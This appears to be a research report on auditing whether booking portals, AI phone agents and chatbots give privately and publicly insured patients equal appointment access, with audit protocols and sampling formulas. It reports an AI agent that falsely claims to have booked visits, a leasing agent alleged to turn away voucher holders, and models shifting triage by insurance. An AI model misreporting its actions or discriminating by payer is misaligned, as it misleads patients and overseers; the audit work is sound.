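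The private patient got the earlier date at 283 listings, the statutory patient at 37, and both got the same date at 172. Some of the 37 practices may keep special hours for statutory patients, while at others the calendar may have changed between readings. If calendar changes caused all 37, and were equally likely to favour either patient, they would also explain about 37 of the 283. That leaves 246 listings, half of the total, so calendar changes can't be the main reason the private patient got earlier dates.

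The interval around the average is probably too narrow because the analysis treats listings as independent, even though doctors in one practice often share a booking rule. If listings came in groups of three whose gaps had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would double (1 + 2 × 0.5). The interval would then widen from about ±4 days to ±6, but the gap would still be large.

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer place their result at or above the top of the range in German telephone studies. Part of the difference arises because the studies use different units. The German telephone experiment by Werbeck and colleagues found a gap of about 13 weekdays, or 18 to 19 calendar days. The relative gaps are nearly the same, since statutory patients waited 2.1 times as long as private patients by telephone and 2.2 times as long on Doctolib. The studies also differ in place, year and specialty, so comparing them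 gives little reason to think that online booking strengthens the preference for private patients.

### Listings with no slot at all

Longer waits may be a smaller disadvantage than finding no slot at all. In *Online Scheduling and the Digital Front Door to Unequal Care*, a commentary on the Berlin study, Joo, Wu and Liao (2026) point out that the study compares waits only where both profiles could book. The private profile found slots at more than twice as many listings. Across gynaecology, dermatology, urology and ear, nose and throat medicine, at least 493 of 801 listings (62%) had a slot for the private profile, while 231 (29%) had slots for both.

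Joo and colleagues also object to using the earliest slot as the only measure of the wait. Two practices might each offer a private patient a visit in 10 days and a statutory patient one in 40. The audit would record the same 30-day gap for both, even if one practice had a single private slot in those 30 days and the other had dozens.

A practice that offers no appointments to statutory patients on a portal may still treat them. Only 2 of Berlin's 405 registered neurologists offered statutory patients slots on Doctolib, although all 405 are authorised to treat them. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg warns in *Terminvergabeportale* (2026) that portals usually don't show all of a practice's hours, and advises patients to ask the practice directly as well. A portal audit measures only access through the portal, and the Berlin audit covers statutory appointments with roughly an eighth of the city's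 specialists in these fields.

The same caution applies to a much larger count by the German insurance broker Fachzentrum Finanzen, reported in Abendzeitung's *63 Tage länger warten*. The broker checked online slots for 25,971 specialists across Germany in October and November 2025. It found that 56.5% offered no slots to statutory patients, and that average waits were 49.1 days for statutory patients and 29.7 for private patients. The article gives no matching share for private patients, so some of the 56.5% may have had no online slots for anyone. The two averages may also cover different practices, because the private average may include some that statutory patients can't book. An insurance broker may gain from making private cover look attractive, although the 19-day gap it found is smaller than the one in Berlin.

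### What the ranking can reveal

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer also compared listings that gave the private patient an earlier date with those that gave both patients the same date.

| Listings | Statutory wait | Private wait |
|---|---|---|
| Private slot earlier (283) | 61.9 days | 12.1 days |
| Same date for both (172) | 37.6 days | 37.6 days |

The paper's abstract gives 61.8 and 12.0 days for the first group and 37.5 and 38.2 for the second. The figures in the table come from the body of the paper and make more sense, because listings that offer both patients the same date must have the same average wait for both.

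This comparison can't show that faster private slots lengthened the statutory wait, because it sorts listings by the same difference it then measures. The researchers conclude that they did, and may be right. But suppose every practice picked its first statutory date and its first private date at random from the next 60 days. Where the private date happened to come first, private patients would wait 20 days on average and statutory patients 40, even though no practice had pushed anyone back. The groups also differ in their mix of specialties. Orthopaedics, where waits are fairly short, makes up 43% of the first group and 17% of the second. The evidence of a preference for private patients still stands, since chance would not produce 283 listings that favour them and only 37 that favour statutory patients.

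For the four specialties with 801 listings, the researchers recorded each listing's position in the search results that the private profile saw. They calculated a rank correlation between position and private wait, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation is reported as 0.574 in the abstract and 0.702 in the body. Either value means that listings with early private slots tended to appear near the top. Listings that offered both patients the same date appeared an average of 58 places, or almost three pages, below those with earlier private slots.

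A platform that simply sorted by earliest slot would produce this apparent penalty for treating patients equally, even if it didn't use insurance status to rank practices. Suppose practice A can see a private patient in 3 days and a statutory patient in 60, while practice B can see either in 20. A would appear first in a private search, and B would appear first in a statutory search.

The Berlin study recorded positions only in the private search, where practices that offer both groups the same dates have longer waits than practices that favour private patients. In a statutory search, the equal-date practices have shorter waits (37.6 days against 61.9), so sorting by wait should rank them higher. The study could have tested this by recording positions again with the statutory filter on. If the practices that favour private patients still ranked higher, something other than the slots open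 to statutory patients would have to explain it, perhaps those practices' private slots or their ratings.

The correlation also appears to combine four separate result lists. If the longest list belongs to the specialty with the longest waits, position and wait will be correlated even if the order within each list is random. An auditor should calculate the correlation for each list separately.

Doctolib probably doesn't sort by earliest slot alone. vzbv searched the site in February 2025, during the Berlin audit, and found that practices with no open slots sometimes appeared above practices that had some. A high position could also lengthen a practice's waits by drawing more patients, which would make the platform's preference for early slots look weaker than it is.

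Kreuzenbeck and Angerer worry that practices will try to rank higher in search results by releasing more early private slots. That could happen in private patients' searches. But if each search counts only the slots open to the patient searching, a practice that took those slots from statutory patients would rank lower in statutory patients' searches, which are far more common.

### Slots that a statutory patient cannot use

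Booking portals sometimes show appointments that the patient can't book. In February 2025, vzbv searched Doctolib and Jameda as a new adult patient with statutory insurance, in one district of Berlin and one of Hamburg. It looked for a family doctor, a gynaecologist and a skin cancer screening. For each search, it tried to book up to ten of the results, stopping just before the final confirmation.

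Of the 80 results, 65 showed a slot but only 29 led to a suitable appointment (21 of 60 on Doctolib and 8 of 20 on Jameda). The other practices took no new patients, didn't offer the right visit type, or treated only self-paying patients. In the Berlin district, Doctolib had no appointment for a new gynaecology patient.

vzbv made no matching searches as a private patient, so these failures don't measure an insurance gap. Private patients would also have found doctors who took no new patients. The skin cancer searches give clearer evidence of steering. Of the 16 practices with slots on Doctolib, 7 offered a covered screening, 4 offered it only for self-payment, and 5 offered no screening the patient could select. Statutory insurance normally covers this screening from age 35.

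vzbv checked Doctolib again from 19 to 21 May 2026, according to *Doctolib-Marktcheck des vzbv*, this time examining 349 appointment types at 37 gynaecology and dermatology practices. More than a third carried a self-payment notice despite the statutory filter, and in dermatology more than three quarters did. A practice can list many self-pay types and still keep most of its slots for ordinary visits, so a third of types needn't mean a third of slots. *Doctolib-App* adds that some notices appeared only after the patient had chosen a practice and a time.

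In the Berlin audit, 96 practices offered the statutory profile services that were self-pay or privately billed, such as extended screening. They offered these services to the private profile in a different form or not at all. Self-pay slots often come sooner than statutory ones, so an auditor who counts them as statutory will understate the gap in waiting times.

According to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, the portals defend themselves by saying that self-pay slots are open to statutory patients too. Statutory patients can book these slots if they are willing to pay, but that doesn't help those who switched on the filter to find a visit their insurance covers. In November 2025, a Berlin court ruled that Doctolib's filter was misleading when it let through appointments at purely private practices, according to heise online's *Berlin Regional Court*. Doctolib has appealed.

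### Evidence from American portals

In their Berlin paper, Kreuzenbeck and Angerer discuss only one earlier audit of this kind, a 2018 American study by Kurtzman and colleagues that compared Medicaid with private insurance across more than 4,000 online primary care listings. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer report that waits did not differ, but Medicaid patients had to travel farther. They call this systematic discrimination, but the evidence they describe doesn't establish that. Distances grow whenever fewer practices take Medicaid, and a listing doesn't show why a practice doesn't accept it. Audits should record distance as well as waits, because measuring only waits would have missed this difference.

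American portals also leave out most specialists. *Wait Times for Scheduling Appointments for Prevention of Macrovascular and Microvascular Complications* covers 1,032 specialists in New York City. Patients could book about 13% of them on Zocdoc and another 26% on the doctor's own website, based on the paper's counts.

In *Patient and Visit Characteristics Associated With Use of Direct Scheduling*, Ganguli, Orav and colleagues (2020) studied 134,225 visits at 17 primary care practices and found that early users of online booking were more often young, white and commercially insured than other patients. A practice that moved its best slots online could therefore disadvantage Medicaid patients even if its portal treated all types of insurance alike.

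Zocdoc's *The End of Ghost Networks* reports on calls to 1,042 providers and stresses that 100% of them were bookable online, but the company included only providers with open slots on its own site. Callers who used Zocdoc's telephone numbers were offered appointments by 67% of the providers, compared with 38% for callers who used numbers from federal directory data. Zocdoc sells online booking and wants state agencies to adopt its data. The study doesn't compare types of insurance, but it is still useful to auditors. Even when callers used Zocdoc's numbers, a third of the practices with open online slots made no offer by telephone, so a portal audit and a telephone audit of the same practices can both be accurate and give different results.

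### A protocol for reading portals

An auditor can deal with most of these weaknesses by planning the readings in advance. The following steps compare statutory and private insurance, but they would also work for Medicaid and a commercial plan.

1. Draw the sample from a register of doctors, then look for each one on the portal. Record those who aren't there. A sample drawn from the portal itself can't show how many doctors it leaves out.

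2. Choose the visit type and a fallback before starting, and use the same one under both filters. If a practice offers the type to only one group, record that as a result.

3. Read the pages without logging in, with cookies cleared and the same search location each time. Where the portal requires an account, use two with the same age, sex and empty history, and swap the insurance between them halfway through. Give both accounts the same insurance for a few trial searches first. Any difference between them must then come from personalisation or a changing calendar.

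4. Read each practice three times in quick succession, with one filter, then the other, then the first again, and choose at random which filter starts. If the first and third readings differ, the calendar has changed, so repeat all three. Publish how often this happened.

5. Follow the booking to the last page before confirmation, and note any charge, age limit or rule about new patients. Count a slot as statutory only if the insurance covers the visit. Never confirm. If the portal reserves a slot while the form is open, cancel and wait for it to reappear before the next reading.

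6. Save each page with the time. Record every slot in the next four weeks as well as the earliest one, along with the distance and the practice's position under each filter. Check the law and the site's terms before using software to collect the pages.

7. Repeat the readings on several days and at different hours. Doctolib tells patients that some practices release slots in stages, so one reading may just miss a new batch.

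8. Merge duplicate listings, and treat doctors who share a practice as a group when calculating the interval. Make the main outcome a usable slot within a fixed time, such as 14 days, so that practices with no slot stay in the comparison.

9. Telephone a random sample of the practices with no usable slot online, using the insurance that found none.

The telephone calls in the last step can change the result considerably. In a hypothetical audit, 40% of practices have a usable statutory slot online and 70% have a private one, a gap of 30 percentage points. The auditor then telephones some of the remaining practices, and 40% offer the statutory caller a visit within the time limit, compared with 20% for the private caller. Access by either route is 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 64% for statutory patients and 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 76% for private patients. The gap narrows to 12 points because many practices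 had kept their statutory slots for people who telephone.

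## Testing AI phone agents and chatbots that book appointments

A patient who finds no slot online and phones the practice may now reach software instead of a receptionist. According to *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025), such agents run on large language models, which generate text from their instructions and the conversation so far. A booking chatbot does the same job in typed messages. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a field audit of how a clinic's phone agent or chatbot treats patients with different insurance. Auditors therefore have to adapt methods from telephone audits, tests of rental software, and laboratory studies of AI agents.

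### From the caller's words to a booking

In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe how one such system, Polaris, works. They built it at Hippocratic AI, which develops phone agents for health care.

Speech recognition software turns the caller's words into text. The language model receives that text together with written instructions and, for scheduling calls, long lists of open slots and doctors. It then generates the next question or reply, which a synthetic voice reads aloud. To search the calendar, book a visit or transfer the call, the model sends a structured request, known as a tool call, to other software. In many systems, a tool call can also look up the patient's coverage. In Polaris, more than thirty other models support the main one, for example by checking the caller's identity or determining whether a case needs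 a person.

An early mistake can affect everything that follows. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of software that transcribes the Spanish "sí" as the English letter C. A similar error in a plan name or member number could make an insured patient look uninsured.

In February 2026, Doctolib's phone assistant booked only free slots and, unlike a receptionist, could not double-book, according to the company's *Fragen und Antworten zum Webinar „Mehr KI. Weniger K.O.“*. It left staff a summary and a transcript of any request it could not complete. Practices cannot train the assistant, because Doctolib improves the dialogue centrally, but they can choose its greeting and whether it records, forwards or refuses each type of request.

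### Where clinics already use them

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) is the most detailed account from a clinic. From March 2026, an AI agent answered every call to a Florida practice with three neurologists. It collected callers' insurance details and used a 21-entry knowledge base, which covered accepted plans and Medicaid eligibility, to answer questions. The practice's backlog of unresolved messages fell from over 500 to fewer than 10.

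The paper is less clear about what the agent did with appointments. Its tables list scheduling among the agent's functions, but according to its methods section, the agent had no connection to the practice's records and staff completed the bookings. The paper also reports 400 to 500 incoming calls a day but only about 64 encounters a day. It gives no results by insurance, and it was written by people affiliated with the practice. The study is good evidence that an agent can become a specialist clinic's first point of contact, but not that the agent books appointments or that it does so fairly.

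The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences first let an AI system take cancellations after hours and later extended this to the whole day, according to KFF Health News' *Call Centers Replaced Many Doctors’ Receptionists*. The same article reports Zocdoc's claim that its assistant can schedule visits without staff 70% of the time. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* reports that a Medi-Cal plan's agent in California has placed more than 800,000 calls. That agent books appointments to renew coverage rather than to see a doctor, but it shows that large numbers of Medicaid members already deal with AI agents.

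### Where a rule about payers could enter

A clinic or its vendor could write instructions telling the model to put Medicaid callers on a waitlist or to offer them later slots first. *Automated Medical Answering Service vs. AI Voice Agent*, a page from the phone-agent vendor Assort Health, presents the ability to follow payer rules as a selling point. Many such rules are harmless, such as not booking visits that the plan won't cover.

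The closest precedent for a harmful instruction comes from rental housing, where some landlords refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a US public subsidy. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) alleges that a property company's AI leasing agent detected voucher holders and told them the company didn't accept vouchers. Open Communities, a fair housing organisation near Chicago, had investigated for more than six months after one renter complained. Open Communities (2024) reports that the investigation covered over 100 properties and that the defendants settled, agreeing not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income. The settlement doesn't prove the allegation. The case was easier to investigate than most insurance steering would be, because the agent allegedly told renters outright that vouchers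 weren't accepted. If an agent offers Medicaid callers later appointments without saying why, an auditor has to compare the appointments it offers to callers with different insurance.

Doctolib (2025) says its phone assistant follows the practice's settings for online booking. If the practice reserves its early slots for private patients, the assistant should offer statutory patients later ones, even though it speaks to everyone in the same way. An auditor can test whether the settings explain a delay by checking the practice's booking portal right after the call, with the same insurance selected. If the portal shows an earlier usable slot than the assistant offered, the settings can't explain the whole delay.

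Software can also control who may book without staff. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) describes testers' reports that a rental platform let landlords use a filter to limit voucher holders' ability to book viewings themselves. The company replied that voucher holders could still contact landlords directly. It removed the filter before settling and did not admit wrongdoing. A clinic's agent would do something similar if it booked commercially insured patients at once but told Medicaid patients to wait for a call from staff.

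An insurance lookup can fail because coverage has lapsed, the agent misheard a number, or the insurer's system didn't respond. A clinic's agent might book commercially insured patients when it can't confirm their coverage but only take messages from Medicaid patients in the same position. Medicaid patients would then get fewer bookings even if the language model had no instructions about payers.

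Invented patients have no valid insurance member number. This may be a bigger problem with an AI system than with a receptionist, because the software may not continue without one. If many calls end this way, the auditor may need the clinic's or vendor's help to set up test records that pass the check.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a line about a child's insurance changed the urgency that one small model assigned in about a fifth of emergency cases, although its instructions ruled out insurance as a factor. This finding is a reason to test booking agents, but it is not evidence about any agent in use.

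### What to record

A yes or no for "appointment offered" misses much of what an agent can do differently.

| Outcome | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slot offered | Every date, site and clinician mentioned, in order | The agent has an earlier slot but mentions it only on request |
| Wait | Days to the earliest usable slot | Calls that end without an offer drop out of the average |
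| Transfer | The point at which it happened, and what staff then offered | Counting every transfer as a refusal |
| Waitlist or message | Whether and when anyone called back | The invented patient has no working number |
| Self-pay suggestion | The price, and whether the caller had already named a plan | Counting a self-pay slot as a covered one |
| Questions asked | Each question and its place in the call | Missing a request made only of one group |
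| Call length | Minutes of conversation, separately from time on hold | Long holds hide a difference in the conversation |
| Wrong information | Statements about plans, referrals or coverage | Treating the agent's mistake as the clinic's policy |

The main outcome should be what the patient finally gets, such as a covered visit within 14 days, including anything staff offer after a transfer or in a callback. At the Florida practice, an audit that stopped when the agent hung up would have found almost no bookings for anyone. But an outcome that includes staff offers reflects the staff's behaviour as well as the agent's, so the auditor should also publish the share of callers the agent booked by itself, which shows who had to make the extra effort.

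If a clinic starts accepting a Medicaid plan and nobody updates the AI agent's list, the agent may turn away every member of that plan. The auditor needs a second source to identify this error, and can call the clinic's staff later to ask whether they take the plan. If they do, the agent refused because its information was wrong. The error harms patients as much as a deliberate refusal would, but the clinic can correct it in minutes.

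The auditor also has to record whether a person or software answered each call. Doctolib lets a practice delay the assistant's pickup or switch it off while staff are taking calls, so the same number may reach a receptionist in the morning and software in the evening. The auditor should place both calls in a pair during the same part of the day. If one reaches a person and the other reaches software, the auditor can't use the pair to isolate the effect of insurance on how either treats callers.

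### Fixed scripts and free conversation

A fixed script works well with a receptionist who asks the usual questions in the usual order. A language model may change the wording and order of its questions from one call to the next, so answers scripted in a fixed order may not match them.

Free conversation avoids that problem. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users with set psychological profiles in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Human raters judged a sample of 488 exchanges and rated only 1% as clearly artificial. But a simulated user can be more persistent in one conversation than in another, so a simulated Medicaid patient may get a later appointment because it never asked for an earlier one.

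A reasonable compromise is to fix the facts and the caller's choices but let the order of the answers vary. The caller opens with the same sentence each time, then answers from a sheet that gives one reply to each likely question. The caller volunteers nothing more, answers any unexpected question with "I'm not sure", and asks once whether an earlier visit is available. The sheet also sets when the caller names the insurance, which allows the late-disclosure test described earlier.

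Test callers should ask for a routine check-up, to reduce the chance that an agent transfers one of them for a reason unrelated to insurance. Polaris transfers callers with worrying symptoms to staff, and patients mention symptoms in 2.74% of its scheduling calls. If callers described a complaint, an agent might mishear it as urgent in one call of a pair and transfer only that caller.

Audits should also use the same voice for both types of insurance, which is easy with an AI caller, so that differences in voice don't create a gap in treatment. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested models that process speech directly, using 170 clinical cases and 36 synthetic voices, and found that their surgery recommendations changed with how the patient sounded.

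Chatbots are simpler to test because the auditor can type the same words each time. *The next frontier of fair housing risk*, by Spencer Fane, a law firm that advises landlords, notes that testers can start chats repeatedly and keep the transcripts. Each test should begin in a new session so that the chatbot has no access to the previous patient's answers.

### Checking that the booking exists

A language model can tell a patient that it has booked a visit when it hasn't. Mukherjee and colleagues reviewed thousands of scheduling interactions and found that the Polaris agent did this in 0.49% of them. The rate fell to 0.13% with a checker that compared the agent's statements with the scheduling system during the call. Other software caught the remaining cases within minutes of the call, in time for staff to phone the patient back.

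The developer reported these figures for its own product, and an agent without such checks could do much worse. The same paper gives an appointment-booking error rate of 13.7% for the main model alone and 0.1% for the full system. The 13.7% must include errors other than false bookings, or come from a different setup, but it suggests that the system depends heavily on the software around the model.

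At Polaris's rates, false bookings would barely affect an insurance audit. At 0.49%, an auditor would expect about two false bookings in 400 calls, too few to compare payers. Checking that bookings are real is mainly useful for catching a far less reliable agent. If the auditor checks 300 bookings and finds none false, the true rate is probably below 1% (the upper 95% limit is about 3/300).

Callers can verify a booking only if they accept it, which most simulated-patient callers avoid. They can ask for a text message or email and then phone staff to confirm the time. If the clinic also uses a portal, the auditor can check whether the slot has disappeared from it. Since each check briefly takes a slot from real patients, it makes sense to verify only a random sample of bookings, with the same share for each payer. Before calling, callers need to have a way to cancel. Doctolib's assistant,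 for example, could not yet handle cancellations in February 2026.

### Why one pair of calls per clinic isn't enough

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same patient can get different answers from the same agent. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this with an AI agent that made six kinds of clinical decision about 16 invented patients. They ran every case ten times without changing anything. Two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time, and across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The decisions included hospital admission and referral, but not appointment slots, so a booking agent's rate could fall outside that range.

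Developers can reduce the randomness by setting a model's temperature, which controls how much its word choice varies, to zero. In the same study, this eliminated contradictory answers from three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave them. Auditors can't change a clinic's settings anyway, so they should test the agent as patients encounter it.

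The randomness makes it misleading to count how often two callers get different answers. Suppose an agent offers a slot to commercial callers 90% of the time and to Medicaid callers 70% of the time. The two callers in a pair get different answers in

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of pairs.

Two commercial callers would get different results in 18% of pairs and two Medicaid callers in 42%, for an average of 30%. Pairs with one caller of each type would differ in 34%, so the 20-point gap in offer rates adds only 4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove the general rule that the rate for mixed pairs equals that average plus the square of the gap, here 0.2² = 0.04. An audit that reports only how many pairs differed could easily miss a large disadvantage. The disadvantage is clear once the differences are split by direction, because 27% of pairs favour the commercial caller and 7% favour the Medicaid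 caller. McNemar's test and the simple difference in offer rates both take direction into account.

Repeated pairs show how much of the variation comes from chance. If an auditor tests *n* clinics with *m* pairs of calls each, the variance of the average gap is

Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(n × m)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the true gaps across clinics, and σ_w² is the variance of a single pair's result around its clinic's true gap, caused by the agent's randomness and changes in the calendar. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

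In an invented audit, σ_b² is 0.09, so clinics' true gaps have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and σ_w² is 0.24.

| Clinics | Pairs per clinic | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 8.1 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 5.5 points |
| 50 | 16 | 800 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 4.1 points |

Repeating calls to the same 50 clinics cannot bring the standard error below 4.2 points, because the extra calls add no information about clinics outside the sample. For estimating the average gap alone, calling 200 clinics once per payer is more precise than calling 50 clinics 16 times.

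Auditors still need to make more than one pair of calls to each clinic, for two reasons. With one pair per clinic, they can't separate chance variation from real differences between clinics. Adding a clinic also takes more work than adding a pair of calls, since the auditor has to find one that uses an agent and confirm its contracts. If it takes *C* times as much work, the most efficient number of pairs per clinic is √(C × σ_w²/σ_b²), where σ_w² is the variance within clinics and σ_b² is the variance between them. With *C* at 6, that is √(6 × 0.24/0.09) = 4.

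More runs also give a more reliable estimate for each clinic. In the invented audit, real differences between clinics account for 27% of the variation in single-pair results (0.09 out of 0.33) and 60% of the variation in four-pair averages. Weilnhammer and colleagues found much steadier behaviour in the chatbots they tested, with a reliability of 0.75 for one conversation and 0.9 for the average of three. They scored risky responses, which may vary less than appointment offers.

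An auditor needs even more runs to draw any conclusion about a single clinic. An agent might offer a visit in 9 of 10 commercial calls and 3 of 10 Medicaid calls. If insurance made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so an auditor who runs this test on 50 clinics should expect up to one such result by chance.

The analyst should average the results of repeated runs rather than take the majority answer, because patients usually call once and get whatever answer comes up. If an agent offers a visit in 90% of calls that mention commercial insurance and 60% of calls that mention Medicaid, the majority answer is "yes" for both, which hides the 30-point gap.

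The repeated calls must also seem to come from different patients. Doctolib's assistant identifies callers by name, date of birth and, if necessary, telephone number, and marks possible duplicates for staff. The auditor should therefore change all three between runs and randomly assign each identity to one of the two payers. The auditor should also spread the runs over several days, because the same appointments are available to calls made minutes apart, so differences between those calls show only the agent's randomness.

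### Updates and shared vendors

An agent can change during an audit without any announcement. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that companies silently update hosted models while keeping the same model name. A clinic or plan can also change its own settings. The California Medi-Cal plan constantly adjusts its calling agent to match how much work its staff can take on.

If an update lowers the offer rate from 80% to 65% for everyone, an auditor who makes all the commercial calls before it and all the Medicaid calls after it will find a false gap of 15 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend recording the time of every run and mixing the conditions in random order, which spreads the effect of an update across both payers. The auditor can also repeat one unchanged profile at the same clinics every week. A sudden shift in its results suggests when an update happened, and the auditor can then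 analyse the calls before and after that date separately.

When clinics share software, their results are no longer independent, and the formula above gives too small a standard error. Receptionists at 50 independent clinics make decisions more or less separately, but those clinics may buy their AI agents from only four vendors. Doctolib, for example, improves its assistant's dialogue centrally, so a flaw in it could affect every practice that uses the assistant.

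If the true gap also varies between vendors, with variance σ_v², and the clinics are spread evenly over *V* vendors, the variance of the estimate grows by σ_v²/V. Suppose the 50 clinics in the invented audit, with four pairs each, use four vendors whose gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points. This adds 0.01/4 = 0.0025 to the variance and raises the standard error from 5.5 to 7.4 points. Calling more clinics that use the same four vendors could never bring the standard error below 5 points. The extra term applies only if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about AI agents in general, rather than about those four products as they stand.

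An auditor should therefore identify each clinic's vendor, include as many vendors as possible and publish the gap for each vendor. Similar gaps across one vendor's clinics would suggest that the shared software is the cause, while widely different gaps would suggest that the clinics' own settings are. According to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*, the vendor's commitment about its AI leasing service in the voucher case applied to all of its clients. It therefore covered landlords who had not been sued.

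## Using AI callers to carry out the audits

Testing an AI phone agent requires calling each clinic several times, which is more than most small teams can do by hand. For *Private Equity–Acquired Residential Treatment Facilities vs Other For-Profit Facilities*, four trained callers called each facility up to three times between June 2024 and April 2025. An unusually large survey by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, covering the eight insurers in its 2023 marketplace, required 28,161 calls for 7,753 simulated patients. An AI caller, software that places calls in a synthetic voice, can make thousands of calls in a weekend and use the same voice and wording every time.

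As of December 2026, no published secret-shopper study of clinics appears to have used AI callers. The nearest evidence comes from telephone surveys, insurers' calls to doctors' offices, and an index of Irish beer prices.

### What the calls cost

The California Medi-Cal plan whose agent has placed more than 800,000 calls to members spent about $370,000 on the software, according to KFF Health News. The plan estimated that making the same calls with staff would have taken 40 full-time workers and cost $2.4 million. That works out to about $0.46 a call with software and $3.00 with staff. HiLabs (2026), which sells AI calling to health insurers, similarly claims that AI calls to doctors' offices cost a fifth as much as manual calls.

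For a rough budget, auditors can assume 2.9 calls per completed request, the vendor-reported average per booked visit in Infinitus' *Leading national health plan automates primary care scheduling at scale*.

| Audit | Calls | Cost with staff | Cost with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs | 1,160 | $3,500 | $540 |
| As large as Pennsylvania's | 28,161 | $84,500 | $13,000 |

Calls to clinics would probably cost more than the table shows by either method, because they involve menus and holds. The table also leaves out the cost of checking the conversations. The Medi-Cal plan's estimate works out at $60,000 a year per worker, or about $29 an hour. At that rate, spending five minutes checking each of the 400 conversations in the smaller audit would cost about $970, more than the software's calls.

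A thorough review takes much longer. Human reviewers in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) spent 24 to 36 minutes on each conversation. At 30 minutes each, reviewing all 400 calls would cost $5,800, more than paying people to place them. Using an AI caller may therefore save no money in a small audit. It saves money in large or repeated audits where people check only a sample of the calls.

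### From the profile to the transcript

A program first assigns each clinic its profiles and the order and times of the calls. It should withhold the insurance details from the language model until the scheduler asks for them. Until then, the model can't behave differently for a Medicaid patient, whereas a human caller usually knows the patient's insurance from the start.

The program then dials. Cheap redialling is useful because more than a quarter of calls to valid numbers in Zocdoc's study went unanswered. Infinitus says its agent tracks when each office tends to answer and adjusts its timing. An auditor should turn such a feature off, because otherwise the second call in a pair will go out at a better hour than the first.

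The AI caller next has to get through the phone menu and any hold. HiLabs says its software can handle keypad and voice menus, escape transfer loops and try fallback numbers. In an audit, both calls in a pair should follow the same menu path and have the same limits on hold time and redials.

The AI caller answers from the kind of fixed sheet described in the previous section and should never invent an answer. If the scheduler insists on a member number or asks for something that isn't on the sheet, the caller should try one scripted reply, then end the call politely and record it as unresolved. If the clinic books a slot, the caller cancels it, as a human caller would.

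The developer of the beer-price caller dropped a line that read each price back for confirmation because it lengthened calls and gave staff time to grow suspicious, according to Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026). An appointment caller should probably still read dates back, because confusing the 13th with the 30th would change the recorded wait by 17 days.

After the call, software transcribes the recording, a second language model extracts the outcome, and people check a sample.

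### The nearest evidence

For the Guinndex, a beer-price index, the AI engineer Matt Cortland had an agent called "Rachel" ring more than 3,000 pubs across Ireland over one weekend in March 2026 to ask the price of a pint of Guinness. Tech.eu reports that 2,052 answered and more than 1,000 gave a price. The project cost about €200, or roughly 7 cents a call, and took a lot of Cortland's time. Only a handful of staff seemed to realise they were talking to software. The Guinndex's *Press Kit* (2026) lists more than 2,000 verified prices, which may include later contributions from the public.

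The project shows that one person can run a large telephone audit cheaply. But calling a clinic is more complicated than calling a pub, because a clinic asks for a name, a date of birth and an insurer, while a pub can state a price in seconds and has little reason to ask who is calling.

Longer conversations have gone less smoothly. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had an AI interviewer call 104 members of a US survey panel in two rounds. It told people at the start that it was an AI. In the second round, 70 people answered, of whom 29 hung up during the introduction and 30 finished the survey.

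| Share of people | March 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued past the introduction, of those who answered | 42% | 59% |
| Finished, of those who continued | 32% | 73% |

Between the rounds, the developers reduced stuttering and delays, and fixed silences in which the software and the person were each waiting for the other to speak. Part of the second group also got a shorter survey, which explains some of the improvement. Among those who got the long version, 57% finished.

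A 41% hang-up rate among people who had joined a paid panel is discouraging. It probably overstates the problem for clinics, where answering calls is part of the job and a booking takes minutes. The study had no human interviewers calling a comparable group, so it is unknown how many people hung up because of the synthetic voice.

The closest commercial use is a pilot that Infinitus describes, in which members of a large US health plan choose a doctor and a time window in an app and an AI agent phones the office to book. The company claims a 97% success rate and 590 hours of members' time saved in the first half of 2026. Each booking took an average of 2.9 calls, so only about a third of calls produced a booking, and the 97% must refer to requests after repeated attempts. The company doesn't break the results down by type of insurance. Its agent also called on behalf of real patients with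 real member numbers, which an auditor lacks.

HiLabs announced in August 2026 that a leading health plan was deploying its calling software, first for quality surveys and later to check directory entries. Like Infinitus's case study, this is a company's account of its own product. The two accounts make it likely that AI callers can get through to scheduling staff, but they give little evidence of whether staff treat those callers as they would treat a person.

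### How people react to a synthetic voice

Most data on how people react to AI on the phone come from calls in which the public talks to a company's software. Mukherjee and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of patients who phoned a primary care call centre refused to engage with the AI agent. When the agent phoned 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results, it connected with 5,019 and completed the conversation with 2,734, or 54% of those it reached. People may be more patient with software when they call because they want something. A scheduler receives the audit call, but also has a reason to stay on the line if the clinic wants new patients.

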